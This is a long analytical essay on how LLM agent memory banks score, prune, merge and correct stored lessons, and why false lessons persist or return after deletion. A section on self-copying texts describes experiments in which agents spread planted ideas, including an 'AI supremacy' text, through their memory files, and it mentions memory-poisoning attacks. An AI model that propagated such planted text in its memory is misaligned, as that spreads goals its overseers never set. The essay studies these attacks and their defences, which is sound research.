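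These are good results for a system with such a simple rule for forgetting, but the systems differ in much more than how they treat unused lessons. In some of the tests, use was also a reliable sign of a lesson's quality. In one, the agent learned the correct answer after every attempt, so it would soon see evidence against any false lesson it used. In the online shop, an agent that reads "Rerun the payments tests until they pass" every day may see it confirmed every day, because the tests do eventually pass. Hippocam would then keep the false lesson fresh while a correct note about the year-end accounts faded. The details of that note would still exist under the summary, but the agent would need some reason to look for them.

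Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, measure use more directly. Their system stores facts from long conversations. After each answer $a$, it gives every retrieved entry $m_i$ credit according to the words they share:

$$\tau_i = \frac{|\text{words}(a)\cap \text{words}(m_i)|}{|\text{words}(m_i)|}$$

The credit is the fraction of the entry's distinct words that appear in the answer. The system adds part of this credit to the entry's importance score only if the model's probabilities for the words of its answer average at least 0.80. A higher score makes the entry easier to retrieve next time. Importance never goes down, because letting it fade made the system worse at questions that combine several old facts.

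On its own, such a rule would tend to reward entries for having been retrieved before, much as Copilot's timestamps do. MEMOIR therefore adds a bonus for entries it has rarely tried:

$$b_i = 0.05\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+t)}{1+n_i}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of questions so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the system has retrieved the entry. After 100 questions, an entry the system has never retrieved gets a bonus of about 0.11, and one it has retrieved 24 times gets about 0.02. The bonus can bring a correct entry back into use after the system has stopped retrieving it.

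Anand and colleagues tested the rule on 1,905 questions about ten long conversations, measuring how much of the necessary evidence appeared in the top five entries retrieved. Without credit or bonus, the figure was 58.8%. Credit alone raised it by 0.4 points, which could be chance. Credit and the bonus together raised it by 1.1 points, and adding the confidence requirement brought the gain to 1.5. When the system could see the correct answers, the gain was only slightly larger, at 1.8 points. For questions that combine several facts, the gain with the confidence requirement was 7.2 points. The effect is real but mostly small, and the experiment didn't test whether the retrieved entries were true.

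The credit formula can favor a stored lesson that has lost its conditions, because the answer doesn't repeat the words that state them. Suppose the agent's answer is "Run the payments tests with `--serial`." The full note ("If tests in the payments module fail at random, run them with `--serial`; they share one database") has 17 distinct words, 6 of which are in the answer, so it scores 0.35. The careless version, "Always run the tests with `--serial`", has 6 distinct words, 5 of which are in the answer, so it scores 0.83. This matters less for the short personal facts that MEMOIR stores. The confidence requirement may not offer much protection against false entries either, since the models in Hu and Qu's experiment were very confident in the wrong answers they had adopted.

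MEMOIR's rule for merging is more reassuring. A model proposes a shorter text to replace a group of entries, and the system accepts it only if it passes three checks. A judge must find nothing missing under at least two of three differently worded prompts, at least 45% of the original content words must remain, and the new text must be at least 10% shorter. If the group contains an entry with a lot of credit, the judge must find nothing missing under all three prompts. The word check caught a merge that the judge had passed, in which paraphrasing had removed specific words such as "kids" and "research" that a later search might need.

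A different model then audited the merges and found lost information in none of 100 that had passed the checks and in 18 of 100 made without them. The checks select among rewrites, and they seem to prevent much of the damage that rewriting does. However, the auditor was a small model that could have missed things. The merges also saved little space, shrinking the bank by 1.4% with the checks and 1.6% without them. The originals stayed in an archive.

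Deletion did much worse in the same audits. The auditor judged that 84% and 64% of deletions lost information under two pruning rules that Anand and colleagues tried and rejected. Any real pruning loses something, so these figures don't show that the lost material mattered. But the retrieval score wouldn't have revealed a problem. A run that merged and pruned freely had one of the highest scores, 59.5%, even though the auditor found losses in 385 of its 615 operations.

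### What the AutoRefine score rewards

Counting successes is the most obvious way to keep a track record, and it is easy to get wrong. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested a system that gives each stored lesson this score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{uses}} \times \log(1+\text{uses})$$

A use is any task in which the lesson was in the agent's prompt, and a success is a use in which the agent completed the task. After every second round of training, the system deletes the lowest-scoring 20% of the lessons with at least three uses.

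The logarithm is meant to discount lessons that have done well in only one or two tasks. That's sensible, but it also lets heavily used lessons outrank lessons with much higher success rates. A lesson with 3 successes in 3 uses scores 1.39, while one with 40 successes in 80 uses scores 2.20. A lesson with a perfect record needs eight uses to match the one that fails half the time. A common alternative is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record before calculating the success rate. The lesson with 3 uses then scores 0.80 and the one with 80 uses scores 0.50, so the small sample is discounted without rewarding frequent use in itself.

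The rule also treats new lessons oddly. The system can't delete a lesson that has been used twice, however badly it has performed. But after its third success, a lesson becomes eligible for deletion with a score of only 1.39, which could easily put it in the bottom fifth if most of the bank has been in use for a long time.

How often a lesson is used depends partly on its wording. "Check the current state before acting" will match almost any search, while a note about the payments tests will match only a few. The score therefore favours general lessons, even if no model judges what they say. This might help explain why vague entries last in some banks, although the old ARC-AGI banks didn't use this score.

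Wang and colleagues compared AutoRefine with a plain bank of lessons that had no such pruning. In their main comparison, with two models on three benchmarks, AutoRefine did better in one of the six settings, tied in one and did worse in four. With a third model, it did better in one setting and worse in two. Averaged over all nine settings, AutoRefine completed 46.7% of tasks and the plain bank 49.0%. Each figure is a mean of only three runs, and several of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

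This difference doesn't show that the pruning did harm, because the two systems also search for and write lessons differently. The AutoRefine version rewrites each task as several search queries and picks a varied set of lessons from the results. It writes its lessons by contrasting up to four failures with up to four successes. Any of these changes could have lowered the success rate, and the pruning could even have helped. To isolate the effect of pruning, an experimenter would keep the searching and writing the same and compare three banks: one pruned by score, one with the same number of lessons deleted at random, and one with no deletion. The random bank is important because shortening the list may help or hurt regardless of which lessons remain.

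The results also provide little evidence about AutoRefine itself, because Wang and colleagues adapted an early version and the current one works differently. The current version, which Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *AutoRefine*, turns what it learns into rules, longer skills or small subagents, depending on what the correction requires. It achieved the best or joint best success rate on five benchmarks.

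In a smaller test, judging lessons by their content worked better. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new lesson before it entered the plain bank, and the success rate in the simulated shop WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. They report no measure of uncertainty for this result, and adding the filtered lessons to their own memory design lowered its success rate. Still, the gain fits the results of Xiong and colleagues, where careful admission helped more than later deletion.

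### Credit for being present

The AutoRefine score has a more serious problem than its logarithm. An entry gains credit whenever it is in the prompt and the task succeeds, whether or not it contributed. If an agent completes half its tasks anyway, an entry with no effect will have about 40 successes after 80 uses. Its score will then be 2.20 and will keep rising as long as the system keeps retrieving the entry.

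More data doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the correct note about `--serial` and a false note about a faulty compiler match the same searches, so the agent always reads them together. Their track records will be identical however many tasks the agent completes, so the system can't use those records to determine which note the agent relied on.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, provide evidence that free-riding could be common. They altered the memories of four agent systems and measured how the success rate changed. In some tests they changed key parts of a lesson, and in others they replaced it with text unrelated to the task or replaced every word with meaningless symbols. They also damaged stored trajectories, for example by shuffling the steps.

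The clearest case is ReasoningBank, which gives the agent lessons but no trajectories. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons, the agent's success rate fell on all four groups of websites they tested. When they corrupted the lessons instead, the success rate hardly changed, and sometimes it rose slightly. Even the meaningless symbols did little harm. The agent apparently benefited from the presence or format of the text, and very little from what the lessons said. Under AutoRefine's score, a row of symbols that was in the prompt for 80 tasks, 40 of them successful, would rank above a correct lesson that was in the prompt for only three tasks, all successful.

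In the systems that provide both trajectories and lessons, corrupting the trajectories usually lowered the success rate considerably, while corrupting the lessons had little effect. The same gap appeared in models of very different sizes. This may help explain why deleting entries based on their past results worked for Xiong and colleagues. Their entries were previous answers, which the agents did copy, so a task's result was good evidence about the entry. The link between a lesson and a result is probably much weaker.

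Specific lessons evidently can change what an agent does, even if its success rate stays the same. For instance, a corrupted lesson might make the agent fail some tasks but stop it from following bad advice in others. Zhao and colleagues found tasks that an agent completed without lessons and failed with them, often because a lesson distracted it from the goal. In the WebShop experiment, removing a single procedure more than halved the number of pages that GPT-5.4-mini turned. When Wang and colleagues gave an agent lessons that GPT-5.5 had written to be either right or wrong, it completed 40% of 30 tasks with the right ones, 20% with the wrong ones and 23% with none. But a count of successes looks much the same whether or not a lesson changes the agent's behavior.

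One remedy is to score each retrieved entry by how much the model's answer changes when that entry is left out. Anand and colleagues tried this in MEMOIR. The scores matched successful retrieval slightly better than word overlap did, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.45, but took ten times as long to compute. Also, if the bank contains two copies of a useful note, leaving out either one changes nothing, so both appear useless. And a persuasive false entry will change the answer too, so a high score shows only that the entry had an influence.

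Testing a long task without an entry means running the whole task again. It would take less computation to withhold each entry at random from some of the tasks it matches, then compare the success rates with and without it. This would deal with free-riding and with entries that mostly appear in easy tasks, since chance alone would decide when the agent sees the entry. But by the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting an entry that raises the success rate from 50% to 60% requires nearly 400 tasks with the entry and as many without it. A busy product could manage that for its most common lessons, but most entries would never get a clear result.

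Credit was just as coarse in the donor game, the resource-sharing experiment that Vallinder and Hughes published in December 2024. New agents read the survivors' complete strategies, so a useless clause in a winning strategy could spread along with the clauses that made it win. An agent's score also depended on how generous its partners were. The divergence between model families also suggests that selecting for success has no single predictable outcome, even when the scores are indisputable.

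### Entries the agent never sees

A track record can only measure entries that reach the agent. On the benchmark introduced in *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026), one agent saw the stored rule for a puzzle on only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle came back. The benchmark presents 25 puzzle rules over 200 rounds. Each puzzle comes back several times with new grids, so the agent can't reuse an old answer. The benchmark penalizes the agent for every wrong answer and every worked example it requests, up to a fixed budget. An agent that remembered each rule perfectly would incur no penalty once it had seen the puzzle.

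That agent used GLM-5.3 Flash, and its software chose which rules to show before it had any information about which puzzle was coming. Once the agent had met all the puzzles, it still used 13.6% of the budget on each one it solved, compared with 17.5% when Lenton and colleagues wiped its memory before every round. Pruning by use would have made this worse, because it would have deleted rules for going unread when the fault lay in how the software chose them.

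Other agents failed even earlier. The same software kept an entry for later sessions only if the agent marked it as global, and the GPT-6 Luna agent never did. Another system loaded its stored entries every time, but they held only general advice, which had no effect on spending.

A much simpler system did better by testing its entries. For each puzzle, it asked the model for a short program and stored the program only if it reproduced the worked examples. When the puzzle came up again, the system ran the stored program first. On new grids for familiar puzzles, this reduced GLM-5.3 Flash's spending by 81% compared with using no memory. The agent that wrote its rules in words saved 25%, and a system that only replayed old examples saved 44%. When Lenton and colleagues explicitly told the agent to write, check and reuse programs in the same way, it saved 74%.

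This is almost pure selection for correctness. Each entry is tested on its own, so none can free-ride on the others, and the system finds the right program by the puzzle's label instead of by a vague similarity. But this depends on having rules short enough to write as programs and examples with correct answers, which most work doesn't offer. The lesson "Run the payments tests with `--serial` while they share one database" can be tested in a similar way, but only by running the tests many times. A lesson about how to word a message to an annoyed customer can hardly be tested. Even in the puzzles, the stored programs didn't measurably help with rules the system hadn't seen.

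### Human approval

Where no automatic test exists, a person can decide which entries to keep. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue for this in systems where several agents share a memory. They compare it to how breeders choose which animals or plants reproduce. They distinguish four "selection regimes", which they present as options for different purposes, not a ranking. The examples in the table come from systems described earlier.

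| Regime | What decides whether an entry lasts | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned persistence | Nothing; plausible entries simply stay | Storing every answer | False entries persist |
| Constitutional or hybrid | Software or a model applies principles that people wrote | Dreaming with a developer's instructions | Gaps in the principles |
| Automatic | A test or score | The AutoRefine score | Good scores on the wrong measure |
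| Human-ratified | A person or a formal review | A developer approving a reorganised bank | Delay and the reviewer's bias |

The paper's evidence comes from one working multi-agent system. Before its operator introduced a review process, an automatically written memory file contained three false entries that were plausible enough to remain until a later audit. Cuadros and colleagues don't give an error rate, because nobody had counted how many entries from that period were correct. The example confirms that false entries can persist without review, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

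Under the new process, an agent could propose an entry for the shared memory if it supplied evidence, and the operator decided whether to accept it. Each agent also kept private notes on its own role without needing approval. This was partly to save effort and partly to stop the agents from becoming too alike, since agents that share all their lessons also share their mistakes. The system kept rejected and outdated entries on record, along with what had replaced them. In one case, a review found defects in a proposed version of the system's own register, and a corrected version later passed.

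Approval didn't stop the agents from making things up. After the approval process was in place, one agent invented an analysis of a source it hadn't read. The operator recorded the incident and approved a new principle that agents should abstain when they don't know. Cuadros and colleagues describe this as the system learning from a failure. That may be right, but they don't report whether agents made things up less often afterwards. An approved principle is only another entry, which an agent may not follow.

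A human reviewer can also be wrong, and one who reads only the entries may be misled by smooth wording, as people were in Ghafouri and Ferrara's retelling experiment. Xiong and colleagues call the strict condition that worked so well for them "human evaluation", but they simulated it by comparing each answer with the correct one, so it shows what a reviewer who never made a mistake could achieve. A real reviewer would have had to judge about 2,400 answers for the health-records agent alone. By comparison, the system that Cuadros and colleagues describe had 12 recorded events and 8 principles.

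I think human approval makes most sense for the few entries that affect many tasks, such as a rule that every agent in a company will read. The reviewer should see the trajectory or test result behind the entry as well as its wording. A reviewer shown only "Always run the tests with `--serial`" can't tell that the original note applied to just one module.

Cuadros and colleagues say that their records from a single system, without a comparison, can't establish that human approval works better than automatic selection or no selection. They also point out that approval could become a bottleneck, that an operator may not understand the subject of an entry, and that it is unclear what should happen when reviewers disagree. They call for an experiment that compares ungoverned, automatically selected and human-approved memories on the same tasks. The experiment should also check the entries that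 each method rejected, because a reviewer who turns down most new lessons will let in few false ones but may also reject many correct ones.

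## Errors that return after deletion or correction

Deleting a wrong entry doesn't always remove the error, because the entry may already have spread. If it contains an instruction to save it or pass it on, the agent may have copied it into another file. Even without such an instruction, the entry may have changed what the agent did in earlier sessions, so that a model that later extracts lessons from the records of those sessions draws the same wrong lesson again. These two forms of self-propagation need different defences.

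### Text that asks to be copied

In the best-documented cases, researchers deliberately designed text to spread between agents. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on to other agents. They had a language model produce many variants of each text and kept the ones that spread best.

In the first experiment, six coding agents shared a project. One started with an idea in its instructions and could only send messages. Another agent counted as infected only if its own memory file ended up clearly promoting the idea. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. Gemini 3 Flash and two other models took up a text about AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not.

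The second experiment more closely resembles how a memory bank works. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files, so an idea survived only if an agent had written it down. In some chains, agents kept passing the text on at the same rate while its content faded. One chain began with an argument for AI rights. That argument disappeared, but agents kept the custom of handing the message to the next agent, which got the text copied even without the original claim.

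Success also depended on where the agent stored the text. The next transmission succeeded 55% of the time when the text was in a file that the software loads into the agent's instructions at the start of every session, and 17% of the time when it was in any other file. The rate was lower for other files mostly because the agent didn't try to pass the text on in the next session. Like an ordinary lesson, then, a self-copying text has no effect if the agent doesn't read it.

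Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped nearly all transmission, even after the researchers tried to develop texts that could overcome it. Agents with a task to do often failed to pass the message on. The researchers also found several attempts at this kind of spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but no evidence that any had been very successful. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes another laboratory attack on a single agent's memory and reports that the attack's persistence depends heavily on how the memory works.

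No published case seems to show ordinary consolidation producing such text by itself. But a mild version could occur if an agent ended a lesson with "Important: do not delete" and a clean-up model obeyed without checking the lesson. Nobody appears to have tested how much such a label protects a lesson.

Some copying happens without any request, because the software saves the whole prompt along with the agent's work. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for harmful text in agent memory, prevents this by leaving retrieved entries out of the record that the memory system uses to write new ones. This is a sensible precaution for any memory bank, but the other form of self-propagation can still occur, because it requires only the actions the agent took after reading those entries, and the record still contains them.

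### From a wrong rule to a new one

Wang and colleagues call this second form "error reproduction". Suppose the online shop's memory bank contains the wrong entry "Random failures in the payments tests mean nothing. Rerun them until they pass." An agent reads it, sees three failures, reruns the tests twice and gets a pass. Its trajectory now contains the failures, the reruns and the success, but nothing about a shared database, because the agent never looked for a cause.

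A model that consolidates this trajectory could reasonably write "Failures in the payments tests usually clear up after two or three runs." It may never have seen the original entry, so the new entry looks like an independent discovery. A later model that merges the two entries will find that they agree.

If a developer now deletes the original entry, the trajectory and the new entry both remain. Wang and colleagues express this in set notation. Let $D^-$ be the stored lessons that descend from a bad one, and let $R$ be the lessons that the system deletes. The remaining descendants are:

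$$D^+ = D^- \setminus R$$

A lesson isn't its own descendant, so deleting only the original leaves $D^-$ unchanged. To find and delete the descendants too, the developer needs a record of which entries were in the prompt during each session. In the paper's scheme, each trajectory keeps the identifiers of the lessons in the agent's prompt, and any new lesson inherits the identifiers from the trajectories it was drawn from. These records identify only possible descendants, because every lesson in the prompt counts as a parent, whether or not it influenced the new one. A harmless note about date formats in the same prompt would also count as a parent of "Failures usually clear up".

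Trajectories are a harder problem because they are accurate. The agent did rerun the tests, and they did pass, but there were things it should have investigated and didn't. A system could ignore every trajectory recorded while the bad entry was in the prompt, but it would lose any other lessons from those sessions.

Errors that cause no visible failure are the most likely to return. They are also the errors that a track record or self-grade is least likely to catch. An entry that recommends a nonexistent flag will produce an error message, which gives the next model a reason to write a correction. An entry that says "Rerun them until they pass" produces a pass, so the next model sees no failure that would prompt a correction.

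### The chance that a bad lesson comes back

Wang and colleagues split the process into three probabilities. They apply each time a model writes a new lesson, and "flagged" means that some fixed test has marked a lesson as bad:

- $q$ (exposure) is the chance that the model's source material includes a trajectory recorded while a flagged lesson was in the prompt.
- $\alpha$ (regeneration) is the chance that, given such material, the new lesson is also flagged.
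- $\eta$ (admission) is the chance that the system then stores it.

The chance that all three happen is $q\alpha\eta$. Suppose 40% of new lessons draw on exposed trajectories, half of those lessons turn out flagged, and the system admits 80% of the flagged ones. Then:

$$q\alpha\eta = 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.16$$

About one new lesson in six is then a stored bad lesson descended from another bad lesson. The numbers are invented and the formula holds by definition, so this calculation can't show that the problem is common, but it does help compare remedies. Leaving exposed trajectories out of the source material brings $q$ to zero. A stricter admission test that let through only 20% of flagged lessons would lower the product from 0.16 to 0.04. Deleting the original lesson stops new exposure, but $q$ may stay high for a long time because the old trajectories are still in the store.

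$\alpha$ is a probability, so it can't exceed 1 even when errors are multiplying. It therefore can't be read like the reproduction number of a disease, where a value below 1 means the disease dies out. At 0.16 per new lesson, a model that writes five lessons adds 0.8 such errors on average, and one that writes 20 adds 3.2. Whether errors accumulate depends on how many lessons the model writes and how quickly the system removes bad ones. All three probabilities can also change as the bank changes.

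A high $\alpha$ also doesn't prove that anything was inherited. A model that sees a test fail and then pass may conclude that random failures mean nothing, even if no old entry misled the agent. If half of the lessons from unexposed trajectories were flagged as well, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 would be no evidence that the parents contributed anything. The error would still return after deletion, but tracing and deleting descendants wouldn't prevent it.

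### Discarding lessons after use

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Anti-Persistence, which stores trajectories and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the system first checks which way of using trajectories has worked best on similar earlier tasks. It can show the agent the raw trajectories, extract a pattern of actions from successful ones, draw up a broader plan from successful ones, or list mistakes to avoid based on failures. It then retrieves up to five suitable trajectories, plus a successful one for contrast if it is analysing failures, and writes guidance for the task if necessary. After the task, it discards the guidance and stores the new trajectory.

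Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents with this design completed 59.9% of tasks on average. Agents that reread their trajectories without writing guidance completed 53.5%, and agents that stored lessons completed 49.0%. So 4.5 points of the 10.9-point advantage over stored lessons came with keeping trajectories instead. Agents that wrote fresh guidance each time also made slightly fewer model calls. The paper's figures work out to 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 for trajectories alone and 10.2 for stored lessons. But calls that include long trajectories can take more compute than calls with short lessons, and the paper doesn't compare the amount of text processed.

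A more direct test compared two versions of the design. Both wrote guidance for the current task, but one then discarded it and the other stored it for later tasks. The table shows the percentage of new tasks each version completed, averaged over three runs.

| Model and benchmark | Discarded | Stored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 | 12.3 |
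| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 3.3 |

This is the paper's best evidence. Discarding lessons worked better than storing them in every comparison, and by a wide margin with the weaker model. This shows that storing lessons did harm, but not that errors reproduced. A stored lesson could do all its damage directly, whenever the system retrieved it for a task it didn't fit. Both versions also kept their trajectories, so an error in temporary guidance could still affect an agent's actions and reappear in guidance for a later task.

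In the experiment with deliberately right and wrong lessons, the agent completed six more of the 30 tasks with right lessons than with wrong ones. This suggests that it acts on its lessons, which is one of the steps by which an error could return. Results with wrong lessons and with no lessons differed by only one task. The researchers didn't check what new lessons a model would write from the resulting trajectories.

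An audit of stored lessons comes closest to testing the loop, but it is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence. The researchers flagged a lesson if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld, but the paper doesn't report how many lessons were in each group, so that gap could be based on only a few.

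Task difficulty could also produce this correlation. A good lesson about a hard kind of task will be flagged, because agents often fail at those tasks whatever they read. Lessons derived from it will probably concern the same tasks and be flagged too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't establish cause and effect.

Screening by GPT-5.5 had improved an ordinary bank of lessons in WebShop, but when the researchers added the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence as a permanent extra store, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. That store was frozen, so new descendants entering it can't explain the drop. More likely, general advice from another source, written before the task was known, competed with guidance written for the task. If so, Anti-Persistence may succeed partly because it fits its guidance to the task rather than because it stops errors from returning.

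An experimenter could test the whole loop fairly easily by planting a wrong rule in half of a set of identical memory banks, letting the agents work for a while, and then deleting the rule. After several more rounds of consolidation, they would count the banks in each half that contained the rule. The banks that never had it would show how often the model generates the rule without having been given it. Repeating the test after removing the trajectories recorded while the rule was in the bank would show how much its return depends on them.

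Anti-Persistence also discards lessons that have been thoroughly tested. Deriving them again for every task has little benefit, and each attempt is another chance to get them wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that future systems might keep lessons that pass an outside check. In the online shop, the system could keep the note about `--serial` permanently if the note passed a controlled trial, and discard the untested explanation for one afternoon's failure when the task ended.

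### Wrong claims in a rewritten summary

Rewriting an entry in place can spoil a correct lesson, as Zhang and colleagues found with ARC-AGI puzzles. It can also leave a wrong claim unchanged, even when the model is given the correct information.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, examined agents that keep a running summary of the task they are working on. After every action, a model writes a new summary $p_t$ from the current subtask $g$, the previous summary, the last action and what the agent now observes:

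$$p_t = f(g,\ p_{t-1},\ a_{t-1},\ o_t)$$

The old summary is part of the input for the next one, so a false statement can carry over without any new evidence for it. The two summaries will then agree, but their agreement is not evidence that they are right. Choi and colleagues call the persistence of such errors "self-consistency bias". Their summaries cover a single task, unlike a lasting memory bank, but a clean-up that updates an entry from its old text and some recent evidence works in much the same way.

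In one recorded attempt, the summary placed the agent in the bathroom and listed a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. When the model updated the summary, it corrected the location but left the claim about the pot unchanged.

The false claim about the pot persisted through several more updates, despite repeated observations that it was empty. The claim became vague and finally disappeared, but the summary never recorded that the pot was empty. The recorded location stayed correct for a while and then became wrong again, although the agent was still in the kitchen.

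These outcomes are easy to confuse when counting errors. The false claim about the pot was gone by the end of the attempt, which would look like a success in a simple count. But the model had only stopped mentioning it, and a model that drops false claims this way may also drop true ones. A count taken just after the location was corrected would also have been misleading. A better method for a memory bank would be to follow each claim through several clean-ups and record separately whether it persists, returns after a correction, or vanishes without one.

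Choi and colleagues chose this attempt after the fact because it showed the problem, so it doesn't indicate how common these outcomes are. The models they trained were also small, with two or three billion parameters, and larger models may well miss fewer contradictions.

The researchers also tried to train the model to write better summaries. One method discouraged large changes in the model's internal representation when the previous summary was altered. It raised the average score on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks from 45.2 to 48.6. Training the model to predict a reward signal linked to progress raised the score to 49.0. The researchers didn't count errors under each method, so these scores don't show whether the summaries contained fewer old ones. A model that ignored its previous summary wouldn't repeat old mistakes from it, but it would also forget everything missing from the current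 observation.

### Entries that used to be correct

A memory entry that was correct when written can become wrong later. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that Bronsdon reported, in which an agent with a memory full of outdated entries did worse than one with no memory. Each run had 160 tasks in four phases. The correct tool for a task stayed the same in the first phase, changed slightly in the second, changed completely in the third, and changed back in the fourth. The agent didn't know when the changes would happen.

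An agent that added every observation to its memory did well in the early phases. Its score of 0.21, compared with 0.31 with no memory, covers only the complete reversal. A second version of the test, using real data files and software tools, gave almost the same scores, 0.203 and 0.298. The old entries still matched the task perfectly, so a relevance-based search kept finding them.

Always using the newest entry did no better because, in this test, the system stored an entry only after a success. Once the correct tool had changed, the agent kept using the old tool and failing, so it rarely stored a new entry, and the outdated entry remained the newest.

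TEPA, the system that Zhou and colleagues propose, counts evidence against an entry as well as for it. Each entry has a key, which identifies its subject, and a value, which is the claim. If $s$ later observations support the claim and $f$ contradict it, the estimated chance that it is still valid is:

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The system withdraws an entry when this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would react too slowly, because an entry with ten supporting observations would stay active until 25 had contradicted it. A separate rule therefore withdraws an entry if its recent success rate, based on at least three outcomes, is below 0.34. Withdrawn entries go into an archive that developers can inspect but the agent no longer retrieves from. With these rules, the success rate during the reversal was 0.950.

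These success rates come from a fixed program that stood in for the agent, with no language model involved. This isolates the effect of the memory rules but removes the noise of real work. If the recent record contains only three outcomes, one success and two failures are enough to withdraw an entry. Advice that works 70% of the time would do that badly or worse in about 22% of such records. A rule that required more evidence would withdraw fewer good entries but take longer to respond to a real change.

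Withdrawal also seems to have slightly worsened performance in the other phases. TEPA outperformed the memory that kept everything by 16.7 percentage points over all 160 tasks and by 74 points during the reversal, which made up a quarter of the tasks. The memory that kept everything must therefore have done about 2.4 points better on average in the other three phases, perhaps because some of its old entries became correct again when the tools changed back.

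In a test where users changed their preferences, outdated entries did much more damage. After a complete reversal, the success rate was 0.138 with a memory that kept everything and 0.837 with no memory. The current session already contained the user's new preference, so the agent didn't need a memory and the old profile could only mislead it. A version of TEPA that also tested new entries before activating them scored 0.872 after the reversal, but over the whole test it did no better than an agent with no memory.

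Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, to answer questions about facts that had changed. It answered 58.3% correctly when the memory kept every version of each fact, and 89.0% with either TEPA or the simple newest-entry rule. The simple rule matched TEPA because the agent received each new fact directly and didn't have to discover it. The test didn't include a model without memory, so it doesn't show that outdated entries make a language model perform worse than it would with no memory. On a version with a much longer history, the model answered none of the questions correctly with TEPA and 35% with the memory that kept everything. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of selecting the right material from so much text.

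All these tests supplied clear keys, which lessons usually lack. "Preferred date format" is an obvious key, and two different values for it clearly conflict. But the new note "Each payments test now has its own database" doesn't mention `--serial`, so a system that looks for a new value under the same key would replace the old note about the database and leave "Always run the tests with `--serial`" active. Even in the controlled test, corrupting 20% of the keys lowered TEPA's success rate during the reversal from 0.950 to 0.777.

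The *MEME* benchmark, by Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, tests whether a memory system carries a change in one fact through to other facts that depend on it, and whether it notices when an old answer has become uncertain. They report that no earlier benchmark covered either ability. A system that linked each lesson to the facts that justify it could at least mark the lesson for review when one of those facts changed.

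### Accepting true corrections and rejecting false ones

Most of TEPA's tests treat newer evidence as right. In normal use, an agent also receives false corrections, such as a rumour, a misread log or another model's mistake. Accepting every correction will soon add new errors to its memory, though resisting all change will preserve the old ones.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, measure these failures separately. Their 56 test episodes use designs from research on human memory. "Plasticity" is accuracy on questions about episodes in which a reliable source changes a stored fact and the system should update it. "Stability" is accuracy on questions about episodes in which an unreliable source contradicts a stored fact and the system should keep it.

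If a test has equal numbers of valid and invalid changes, a system that accepts every change and one that never changes anything could both score 50% overall. The paper therefore also reports the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is zero for both systems. A developer who wants to know why errors survive needs the separate accuracies, because loosening the rules for corrections would help the system that never changes anything but not the one that accepts every change.

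Overall accuracy among the six memory systems tested ranged from 41.5% for Mem0 to 88.4% for A-Mem, compared with 88.8% for a model that could read the complete episode. Most systems were better at giving a fact's current or previous value than at identifying the source of a value. This is a serious weakness because the source is often the only way to tell a correction from a rumour.

However, the episodes are short and don't measure how many false entries remain after repeated clean-ups. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which detects false memories from a model's internal activity, doesn't measure this either.

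Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed false claims for longer in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. Some agents in a simulated network promoted an invented claim through messages and web articles. In each round, the other agents searched the web articles, read their neighbours' messages, decided whether to accept the claim, and rewrote their private memories. Any agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it. In the most susceptible setting, 96.0% of the other agents came to accept the claims.

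The researchers then silenced the agents that had started the campaign, but acceptance barely declined. This resembles deleting a bad lesson while keeping what was derived from it, since the other agents' articles and private memories remained. The original false articles were also still available, so it isn't surprising that the other agents kept finding the same evidence and believing it. Acceptance also stayed high in a version where these agents never published anything, so their own articles weren't essential.

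The interventions lowered acceptance of false claims from 84.4% to 27.8% at best. Refutations of the specific claim and corrections on the simulated web worked better than general precautions given in advance. By contrast, a short general warning almost completely stopped the self-copying texts. A likely reason is that an agent can recognize a self-copying text by its form, but has to check an ordinary false claim to tell it from a true one. In the online shop, a general warning about bad lessons would probably do little to stop the agent from following the advice "Rerun them until they pass". An entry stating that the tests share a database, with a link to the trial that showed it, would give the agent a specific reason to reject that advice.
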